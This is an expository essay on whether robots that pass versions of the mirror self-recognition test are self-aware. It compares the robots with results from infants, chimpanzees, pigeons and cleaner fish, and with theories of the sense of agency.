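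These explanations are compatible, and the mark test alone cannot distinguish between them. Children's difficulty with delayed video suggests that an 18-month-old does not yet have a complete and lasting concept of herself. The body-mapping explanation accounts for children touching the mark, but not for the embarrassment that often comes with it.

### Does a baby with a mobile have a sense of agency?

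Experiments with much younger babies raise the same question of how much to read into a performance. In the mobile paradigm, which dates from the late 1960s, a researcher ties a ribbon between a baby's limb and a mobile hanging over the cot. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) review the results in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*. From about two months, babies move more when the ribbon is connected. At five or six months they move the connected limb more than the others, often within the first minute. Babies connected to the mobile also move more than babies whose mobile moves just as much but at random, so excitement alone doesn't explain the extra movement.

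Some psychologists took this as evidence of a sense of agency. Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues tested the inference in 2018 with a simulated "babybot". It had four limbs, each of which it could hold still or move between high, middle and low positions. It learned only by repeating movements that had been followed by movement of the mobile. It made no predictions and had no representation of its actions as causes. Even so, it came to move the limb connected to the mobile more than the others, over roughly the same time course as babies do.

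The simulation shows that the behaviour is not sufficient evidence of a sense of agency. Babies may still have one, since they may produce the same behaviour in a different way. Researchers therefore turned to something the babybot did not do. When a researcher disconnects the ribbon, some babies briefly move the limb even more before they slow down. This "extinction burst" might mean that they expected the mobile to move and are checking what went wrong. Spisak and colleagues caution that many studies have not found it.

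Other evidence suggests that babies form expectations. In *From movement to action*, researchers recorded babies' brain activity when their movements stopped producing an effect. Babies whose brains showed a characteristic response to a mismatch also had a more pronounced burst of movement in the limb that had produced the effect. In *Infants Display Anticipatory Gaze During a Motor Contingency Paradigm*, a robot clapped whenever a baby moved its right leg. The study tested only 15 babies, aged six to nine months, but those who learned the connection typically looked at the robot about 0.3 seconds before it clapped. The babybot had no expectation of what would happen next, so it could not have looked ahead.

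In recent simulations, Spisak and colleagues used a small neural network that chooses a movement and predicts what the mobile will do. A wrong prediction makes that movement more "interesting" and so more likely to recur, and a correct one makes it less so. The model favoured the connected limb, responded less to a randomly moving mobile, and sometimes showed a burst of movement after the limb was disconnected. Like babies in a recent experiment, it also responded more clearly when the mobile was either fully on or fully off than when the mobile moved in proportion to the limb.

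When the researchers removed prediction, the model no longer matched the babies' behaviour properly, so they suggest that babies use prediction too. This is plausible, but babies may not need prediction even if this model does, and the babybot had already produced the basic preference for one limb without it.

In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) obtained the burst differently, with a model that actively tests hypotheses about what makes the mobile move and tests again when an expectation fails. Since either simple surprise or reasoning about causes can produce the burst, researchers cannot tell from it which of these a baby is using. Neither program gives any reason to suppose that it experiences itself as a cause. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* describes a continuing debate over how early a sense of agency begins and which behaviour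 would validly measure it.

The problem extends to robots that rely on prediction error. In *A match does not make a sense*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius examine whether a match between expected and actual sensation is enough to explain a sense of agency. Butz and colleagues note that people have little or no sense of agency when someone else moves their arm, although what they see still agrees with what they feel. This suggests that it matters who starts the movement. A five-month-old could therefore match what it feels in its legs to a television picture of them without experiencing itself as the one moving them.

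### Which infant results the robots match

Jacquey and colleagues observed in 2019 that roboticists generally borrowed ideas from developmental psychology without trying to explain its data, and that psychologists rarely used robots to test their explanations. Few of the robots were built to match a child of a particular age, so any comparison has to be made afterward.

| What children do | Age | Closest robot | Main difference |
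|---|---|---|---|
| Tell live movement from a recording | 5 months | Nico (2007) | Designers supplied the categories |
| Do so from moving dots alone | 5 months | Stoytchev's arm | Needed distinct coloured markers |
| Tell a normal live view from a reversed one | 3 to 5 months | TIAGo | Trained beforehand on which direction to expect |
| Find their own face familiar | 5 to 6 months | Nao | Learned the face on the assumption that it was its own |
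| Touch a mark seen in a mirror | 18 to 24 months | Nao | Recognition assumed and arm postures taught |
| Recognise themselves in a delayed video | 3 to 4 years | None | Timing methods would reject the recording |

TIAGo's place in the table is a prediction from the design of its contingency classifier, because nobody showed it a reversed picture.

Even the closest matches compare different kinds of evidence. A baby who looks longer at one screen shows that it can tell the screens apart, but not that it recognizes itself on one of them. Bahrick and Watson say explicitly that their results leave this question open. Nico, like the baby, could sort what it saw, but it applied the label "self" only because Gold and Scassellati had given that name to one of its three models. The robot would have sorted objects the same way if they had named that model "category A".

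Researchers also cannot assign a robot a developmental age based on its most advanced performance. By the time children touch the mark, they have been detecting contingencies for more than a year, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' Nao reached for a mark without detecting any. It would probably have reached for its face even if researchers had shown it only a recording. Three-year-olds tend not to do that, but this difference would not show that the robot had a more lasting sense of self.

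For the same reason, Nico's four minutes of learning do not show that it learns faster than a child who takes two years. The two figures are for different tasks, and the fair comparison is with the five-month-olds watching their legs. These infants preferred the recording in the first minute, by 66% to 34%, but they had already had five months of practice with their bodies.

The comparison still helps narrow down why children don't pass the mark test until their second year. If a simple program can learn to detect contingency in minutes, and babies can do it by five months, then difficulty detecting contingency is unlikely to cause the delay. The cause has to be something Nico lacked, such as the ability to relate the image to places on the body, an understanding of mirrors, a reason to touch the mark, or an idea of "me".

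The infant results support only part of Gold and Scassellati's explanation, which is that animals learn richer models whose predictions of a limb's position fail at a mirror. Rochat and Morgan found that babies register the direction of their movements, so their models are richer than Nico's. But Bahrick and Watson's five-month-olds saw their legs on a television about 76 centimetres away, well away from their real legs, and still detected that the image matched their movements. An image in the wrong place does not seem to prevent them from detecting the match at five months, so it probably isn't what prevents them from recognising themselves in a mirror at fifteen months.

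## Does passing show self-awareness? The arguments and replies

Infants detect contingency about a year before they touch a mark, so a robot that detects contingency has not yet done what psychologists usually treat as evidence of self-awareness. People have still drawn conflicting conclusions about self-awareness from the robots. Some say a robot that passes a mirror test is self-aware, while others say the test must be a poor one if a robot can pass it. Some researchers hold that detecting contingency already amounts to a minimal self, whether or not the robot ever finds a mark.

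### "It passed, so it is self-aware"

Most of the excited headlines depend on an argument of this form:

1. Anything that passes the mirror test is self-aware.
2. This robot passed the mirror test.
3. Therefore this robot is self-aware.

The conclusion follows only if "the mirror test" means the same thing in both premises, and so far it has not. Gallup meant a test in which chimpanzees explored their bodies at a mirror and then found a mark they could not feel. Nico's test had no mark, and although Nao's did, its designers assumed that the robot recognised itself and taught it where to move its arm. Takeno's argument adds premises about control and consistency, but it also relies on a task without a mark.

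Gallup defended the general premise by asking how an animal could know whom it is seeing in a mirror if it did not know who it was (quoted in Epstein and Koerner's *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, 1986). The question assumes that the animal already knows who it is before it looks. But an animal could also recognize itself from the way the reflection moves, and so learn something new about itself. Nico's software classified the robot's reflection correctly using only a record of when its motors ran.

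If a future robot completed every step of Gallup's procedure, its success would still be weaker evidence of self-awareness than a chimpanzee's, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a pass would be without self-awareness. Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30% to 40% of individuals pass, according to *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025). Suppose, as an invented example, that self-aware animals pass 40% of the time and other animals 2% of the time, since few untaught animals would touch a hidden spot by accident. A pass would then be 20 times as likely from a self-aware animal, and someone who started with even odds should end up about 95% confident that the animal is self-aware.

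Engineers who want a robot to pass the mirror test will keep working until it does. If the finished robot would pass 95% of the time with or without self-awareness, then passing neither raises nor lowers the probability that it is self-aware.

A pass that nobody had planned would be more impressive, but it would not necessarily show self-awareness. Nobody designed Grey Walter's tortoises to dance in front of a mirror, yet a lamp and a photocell completely explained the dance. What matters is whether something simpler than self-awareness would have produced the same behaviour. Psychologists have to estimate this for a chimpanzee, but a roboticist can read the robot's program, and its behaviour at the mirror then adds little further evidence.

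### "Something simple passed, so the test is no good"

The 2% in that calculation is the figure that critics of the mark test dispute. Their argument runs in the opposite direction:

1. Something without self-awareness can pass the mirror test.
2. If so, passing does not show self-awareness.
3. Therefore passing does not show self-awareness.

In *Reflections of Consciousness*, Haikonen (2007) described very simple machinery that could pass the mirror test, and concluded that passing does not by itself demonstrate self-consciousness. He then outlined more complex machinery that would also pass and that people might reasonably consider self-conscious, so he left open the possibility of a self-conscious machine.

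Gold and Scassellati's argument grew out of a dispute in psychology. Gallup and others hold that a subject needs social understanding to recognise its reflection, because it must have some idea of how it appears to others. They point out that children start to recognise themselves at about the age when they start to show sympathy for people in distress. Mitchell's kinesthetic-visual matching requires no such understanding. Nico had no social understanding and still picked out its reflected arm, so social understanding is not necessary for that task.

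Gold and Scassellati went further and suggested that the mirror test may not be about self-awareness at all. Scassellati also told Yale Alumni Magazine that Nico cannot think or reflect about itself, and that perhaps "we shouldn't be thinking of this as a high-level, complex thing". This argument has an obvious gap because Nico did only part of the mark test, although the pigeons that Gold and Scassellati cite did more of it.

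### The trained pigeons

Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner published the pigeon experiment in 1981. Skinner was the best-known of the behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour by an animal's history of learning rather than its mental states. Epstein and Koerner describe the procedure.

The researchers trained three pigeons over ten days. With no mirror present, they stuck blue dots on parts of each pigeon's body that it could see and rewarded it with food for pecking them. Then they added a mirror and rewarded the pigeon for pecking dots on the walls and floor. Eventually they flashed a dot only while the pigeon was facing the mirror, so it had to turn round and peck the place where the dot had been. They never combined the two exercises, so no pigeon had seen a dot on its own body in the mirror.

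For the test, the researchers stuck a dot on the pigeon's breast and put a white bib round its neck. A pigeon standing upright could just see the dot in the mirror, but if it lowered its head to look, the bib covered the dot. None of the birds pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror. When the researchers uncovered the mirror, the birds began pecking within seconds at the part of the bib that covered the dot. One bird that wore the bib without a dot made no such pecks.

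| | Chimpanzees (Gallup) | Pigeons (Epstein, Lanza and Skinner) | Nao (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Ten days with a mirror, no training | Ten days of training with food rewards | Pictures of its reflection, and arm postures set by hand |
| Explored its body at the mirror beforehand | Yes | No | No |
| Responses to the mark without a mirror | One in 30 minutes | None in 3 minutes | Not reported |
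| Responses with a mirror | 4 to 10 per animal in 30 minutes | 29 from three birds in 3 minutes | Three example trials for each of two robots |

The pigeons responded more than ten times as fast as the chimpanzees. Their training to peck dots for food probably explains this more than any difference in recognition does.

Skinner and his colleagues concluded that nobody should attribute the pigeons' result to self-awareness. According to Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness*, Gallup replied that they had left out an essential part of the procedure. An animal should use the mirror to explore its own body before anyone marks it, and the pigeons had not done so. Researchers still use this standard. *Wild recognition* (2025), a study of wild baboons, uses spontaneous exploration of this kind as its criterion for mirror self-recognition.

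In reply to the objection that the pigeons had been trained, Epstein and Koerner argued that chimpanzees and children also learn to touch spots on their bodies and to use mirrors, but without a teacher and over a much longer time. They held that any animal that has acquired both skills will pass. This is a good answer to the claim that training alone disqualifies the pigeons. It does not fully answer Gallup's point, because a chimpanzee that picks its teeth at a mirror has already connected the reflection with its own body, and the pigeons gave no sign of having done so before the test.

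They also objected to using a "self-concept" to explain a pass. Newton had warned against explaining a liquid's slow movement by its viscosity, because viscosity only describes how the liquid moves. Similarly, if the only evidence for a chimpanzee's self-concept is its behaviour at the mirror, the self-concept does not explain that behaviour. The objection is fair when "self-concept" is only a label, but it has less force against theories such as Mitchell's, which specify what the animal has to match with what and so predict which animals should fail.

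The two sides also disagreed about whether the result was reliable. Gallup cited a failed attempt to repeat it with two pigeons. According to Epstein and Koerner, the researchers who made that attempt never completed the training properly and gave up on one bird after nearly a year. Cheney later replicated the result in all four pigeons tested.

Monkeys are a harder problem for the idea that two skills are enough. Epstein and Koerner themselves describe rhesus monkeys that touched marks on their own stomachs and on their companions' faces but never on their own eyebrows, although one pair had lived with a mirror for over 1,000 hours. Other macaques use mirrors to find objects. If the same monkey had both skills and still failed the test, that would count against the idea. Boyle raises a related objection to the view, close to what Gold and Scassellati suggested, that passing requires only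 the ability to use displaced visual feedback. Monkeys use this ability to steer a cursor on a screen, yet they do not recognise themselves in mirrors.

### What a simulation can prove

James Anderson and Gallup responded to the robot builders in a 2015 review of mirror research on primates. In a passage that Lanillos and colleagues quote, they argued that simulating some features of self-recognition by training or programming does not make the underlying mechanisms "the same, similar, or even remotely related".

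This reply shows why simple robots don't support the more ambitious conclusion that people draw from them. A child can fake a fever by holding a thermometer against a hot-water bottle, but thermometers still measure fever in children who don't cheat. Similarly, Nico and the pigeons can show that passing doesn't prove self-awareness without showing that chimpanzees pass in the same way.

The builders of these simulations largely accept this. Epstein (1984) wrote in *Simulation Research in the Analysis of Behavior* that even a successful simulation with animals gives only a "plausibility proof" of how a human behaviour arises. Scassellati compared himself to an ornithologist who builds an aeroplane, which won't explain everything about birds but can reveal the forces they have to deal with.

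The reply also creates a problem for Gallup's side, because if one behaviour can come from unrelated mechanisms, a chimpanzee's pass does not show which mechanism produced it. Anderson and Gallup can point to the days of grooming beforehand, but grooming is also behaviour, and Epstein and Koerner offer a simple explanation for it. A chimpanzee that happens to clean its teeth at a mirror sees its hand move and feels the food come loose, so it gradually learns to use the reflection to guide its hand. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees learn this way, but the possibility makes a pass less decisive. Gallup's side could also argue that a chimpanzee's brain resembles a human one and is therefore more likely to work in a similar way. That argument is reasonable, but it relies largely on evidence about the brain rather than the mirror test.

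It is also unclear how much training turns a performance into a simulation. Boyle reports that Anderson and Gallup dismissed trained macaques on these grounds, although the macaques passed the mark test and began to explore their bodies at the mirror. The babies who recognised themselves early had also been prompted to touch their faces, yet no one would say they were only simulating. A training history is a reason to look for a simpler explanation, but it does not by itself show that the simpler explanation is correct.

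This criticism most weakens the claim that a robot is self-aware. People who make that claim would have to show that the robot shares the relevant mechanism with people, and researchers do not know what that mechanism is. Lanillos and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that it is debatable whether any robot recognises itself in the way a chimpanzee does, so they studied the sensorimotor processes that underlie self-recognition.

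### A fish that recognises its photograph

Researchers can make the mark test more informative by ruling out the simple mechanisms one at a time. Kohda and colleagues have tried this with the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. When they marked the fish's throats with a brown spot resembling a parasite, 37 of 38 scraped their throats after seeing the spot in a mirror. None of the ten fish with a blue or green spot did. The team concludes that many species may have failed the test because the mark meant nothing to them.

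The fish could have recognised themselves by matching movements, as Nico did, so the researchers switched to photographs. Fish with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers made photographs that combined one fish's head with another's body, the fish did not attack those that showed their own face. In another test, unmarked fish saw a photograph with a brown spot on the throat. They scraped their own throats only if the photograph was of themselves and they had seen a mirror before.

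A photograph doesn't move, so matching movements cannot explain these results. Kohda and colleagues infer that the fish have a mental image of their own faces and count this as "private self-awareness". They propose that it already existed in the early ancestors of modern vertebrates.

That label goes beyond the evidence. Kohda and colleagues take the term from the psychologist Alain Morin, who uses it for awareness of things that others can't observe, such as one's emotions and goals, but anyone can see a face. Nao could probably do something similar to the fish with its learned picture of its face. A photograph of its own face in the right position would produce small errors, while one of the other Nao, which has custom covers, would produce large ones. If the photograph of its own face had a mark on it, Nao would reach for its own face. The fish are still more impressive, because nobody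 taught them where to scrape. But the photographs rule out only one simple mechanism, and the fish could be using another, a stored picture. Kohda and colleagues are more cautious about what follows from a pass. Gallup came to believe that it shows an understanding of other minds and of death, but they do not.

### "Detecting contingency is already a minimal self"

Roboticists who accept all these doubts about the mark test can still claim something for their machines:

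1. A minimal self consists in distinguishing the effects of one's own actions from other events.
2. A robot that detects contingencies, or matches predictions with sensations, does this.
3. Therefore the robot has a minimal self.

Much of the support for this argument comes from the comparator model, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes. A person's intention specifies a desired state of the body, and a controller turns it into a motor command. After the body moves, the brain estimates its new state from sensory feedback, and a comparator issues a corrected command if this differs from the desired state. Waiting for feedback makes correction slow, so the motor system also uses a copy of the command to predict the feedback, then compares the prediction with the actual feedback. In *The case for the comparator model*, Carruthers (2010) defends the idea that a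 match between these two produces the sense of agency. If someone else pushes the person's arm, the motor system has made no prediction or a different one, so there is no match.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues explain that physiologists developed this kind of comparison in 1950 to explain how animals control their movements, and that later researchers extended it to the experience of agency. There is good evidence that the comparison matters to adults. When experimenters distort what people see of their own movements, people are more likely to deny having made them. In another study, people found it much harder to recognise their own hands when someone else moved their fingers.

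Some roboticists have used this evidence to build the comparison into a machine. Alexandre Pitti and others built a robot head that learned to anticipate how its sensations would change as it moved. They described the result as one of the most basic levels of self-awareness and connected it with a sense of agency.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues think this step is a mistake. Adults may have a sense of agency whenever predictions and sensations match, but they also have many other abilities that could help produce it. Researchers can't assume that an infant or a robot has those abilities. Adults might therefore feel agency when there is a match, without the match being enough to create that feeling in something that lacks it.

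They also ask what information a match between prediction and sensation contains. It could classify the sensation as "self-produced", or it could represent the prediction and the sensation as equal. Neither represents the system's action as the cause of the event. A sense of agency requires representing an action as one's own, perceiving an event and linking the two causally.

An ordinary printer compares the expected and actual results of a command. It signals its rollers to feed paper and reports a jam if a sensor doesn't detect the paper within a second or so. Few people would think that the printer has any sense of having moved the paper.

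### Goals, causes and degrees of self

Lanillos and colleagues responded to this criticism with a "double comparator", in which a contingency classifier supplements TIAGo's prediction errors. The classifier returns the probability that the robot's action produced the movement in view. The robot uses this probability to choose which examples to learn from and to adjust its score. It is doubtful whether either use amounts to representing a cause. Ye's method comes closer because it compares predictions made with and without knowledge of an action, which measures the difference the action makes.

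A newer challenge is that even adults' sense of agency may not depend on prediction. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) had participants aim at areas on a screen and manipulated the feedback. When a movement should miss the target but the screen shows a hit, the comparator model implies a weak sense of agency, because the person would have predicted a miss. If people instead compare the result with their goal, the sense of agency should be strong. In both experiments, only the match between result and goal affected the sense of agency.

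If this result holds more widely, robots that compare results with predictions have copied the wrong comparison. Nico moved its arm to random positions and had no goal for the results to meet. TIAGo did have a goal for its hand, but p_self did not depend on whether the hand reached it. However, the study's participants were adults who already had a sense of agency, so Zaadnoordijk's objection applies here too. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target but has no sense of agency, so comparing results with goals would not by itself give a robot one.

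Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, defend a more gradual view of the self. They divide it into a minimal self, mainly body ownership and agency, and an extended self, which includes memory of one's past, relations with other people and a life story. The minimal self requires no reflection and no awareness of persisting through time. Its parts can be present to different degrees, and several mechanisms may contribute to each, so a robot could have some of the parts, or weak versions of them. Hoffmann and colleagues take a compatible approach to the mirror test, dividing it into components that a robot can have separately.

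Prescott and colleagues agree that the simple comparator model is inadequate. They also note that few current robots have skin over their whole bodies, and hardly any sense their internal condition the way an animal senses hunger or breathlessness. On this account, TIAGo has the beginnings of one part of a minimal self.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues deny that matching is enough for an *experience* of agency, but the gradual view can still count matching as an early component of something larger. The two positions conflict only when someone describes that component as the whole. Prescott and colleagues come close to doing this when they write that a sense of self can "emerge" once a robot has suitable modules, because they also define the sense of agency as an experience.

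### The double and the paralysed person

Nico and TIAGo would both wrongly label a perfectly synchronised double as self, so contingency detection is not sufficient for knowing which body is one's own.

Defenders can reply that a minimal self only has to identify what its own commands produce. Research on people gives this reply some support. Prescott and colleagues describe experiments in which people who remotely operated a humanoid robot came to feel, to some extent, that its body was theirs. In another experiment, people reported that an extra robotic thumb felt more like part of them after they had trained with it for five days.

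But the reply defends agency by separating it from ownership of a body. A person who controls a distant robot can still know that she is sitting in a chair, and she can use touch, pain and memory to work out which body is hers. Nico and TIAGo have no way to correct the mistake. So contingency detection isn't enough for identifying oneself, though it may be enough for sorting sensations by their source.

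The other case is a completely paralysed woman who sees her reflection, or an old photograph, and knows it is her because she remembers her face. None of her commands produces any movement, so she has no contingencies to detect, and Nico's program would not label a motionless figure like hers as self. Kohda and colleagues similarly point out that people in general recognise themselves in motionless portraits.

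One could object that she learned her face at mirrors when she could still move. That may be true, but it would make contingency detection important only for *acquiring* self-recognition, not for having it now. Someone paralysed from birth might still learn which face is hers from what other people tell her, or by noticing that the figure in the mirror wears her clothes and is next to her mother.

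She may also keep a sense of agency. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) notes that research has focused on visible movements and their effects, although broader theories allow for agency beyond the body. When the woman makes a decision or does a sum in her head, she can experience herself as the one doing it. A theory that explains the self only through motor commands cannot account for this experience.

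### From function to experience

A robot that handled both cases correctly might be able to distinguish its body from a double, remember its face and represent itself as the cause of its movements, but its performance would not show whether it experiences anything. Bringsjord accepts this limit when he calls his successful robots zombies.

Failing the mirror mark test is poor evidence that an animal has no experience. *Through the looking glass* (2022), a study of dolphins, reports that macaques and carrion crows show the same behavioural and brain responses that researchers use as markers of conscious perception in people. Yet carrion crows fail the mark test, and researchers dispute whether macaques pass it. *Conscious birds* (2025) treats self-awareness as one aspect of consciousness among others, with levels of its own. A single pass or fail cannot capture all of these aspects and levels.

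Prescott and colleagues note that people can also be conscious without their ordinary sense of self, as some are during meditation or under psychedelic drugs. If experience can continue without a self-model, it is harder to argue that building a self-model is what produces experience.

They nevertheless think robots can help with the question. They cite three conditions that Olaf Blanke and Thomas Metzinger proposed for the simplest experience of being a self: identifying with the body as a whole, locating oneself in space and time, and having a weak first-person perspective. A robot with cameras and a model of its body has roughly this kind of perspective, because it senses the world from a place that nothing else occupies. Prescott and colleagues think robotics is well on its way to the necessary complexity. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher has described a robot with a predictive model,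 built by Jun Tani, as a possible example of such a self.

Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke set a higher standard. They argue that an animal differs from existing robots because it continually maintains its own organisation. It has to regulate its body to stay alive, whereas a robot can sit in a cupboard for a year. A program that keeps the battery charged would probably not satisfy them, because the robot would still not be producing and repairing itself.

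Mirror experiments cannot show which of these views is right, because people on both sides can accept every result. Someone who thinks experience depends on the right organisation of information will count a good self-model as progress towards it, but someone who thinks experience requires a living body will not, however accurately the robot touches the mark.

The disagreement also bears on what robots people should build. Metzinger has warned against building robots with subjective experience because they might suffer. Prescott and colleagues reply that if robotics is approaching that point, it may be better to reach it knowingly and with the consequences in mind.

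### How people judge a robot that recognises itself

Most people who meet a robot will not examine its program. In Magnus Söderlund's experiment, people rated a household robot's service more highly when the robot seemed able to recognise itself. According to a summary from the Stockholm School of Economics, he attributed the higher ratings to people's beliefs that the robot could learn and that it had a theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and want.

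Such an analysis is weaker evidence than the basic comparison. Söderlund varied the robot's self-recognition, but participants formed their own beliefs about its mind, and they may have credited it with a better mind because they liked its service.

The participants' inference resembles that of Gallup, who held that animals that recognise themselves can use their own experience to understand the minds of others. Even if this is true of chimpanzees, the inference fails for a robot like Nico, which could pick out its reflected arm but had no information about what anyone was thinking. A manufacturer could add the same ability to a household robot, and customers might then trust it to understand them.
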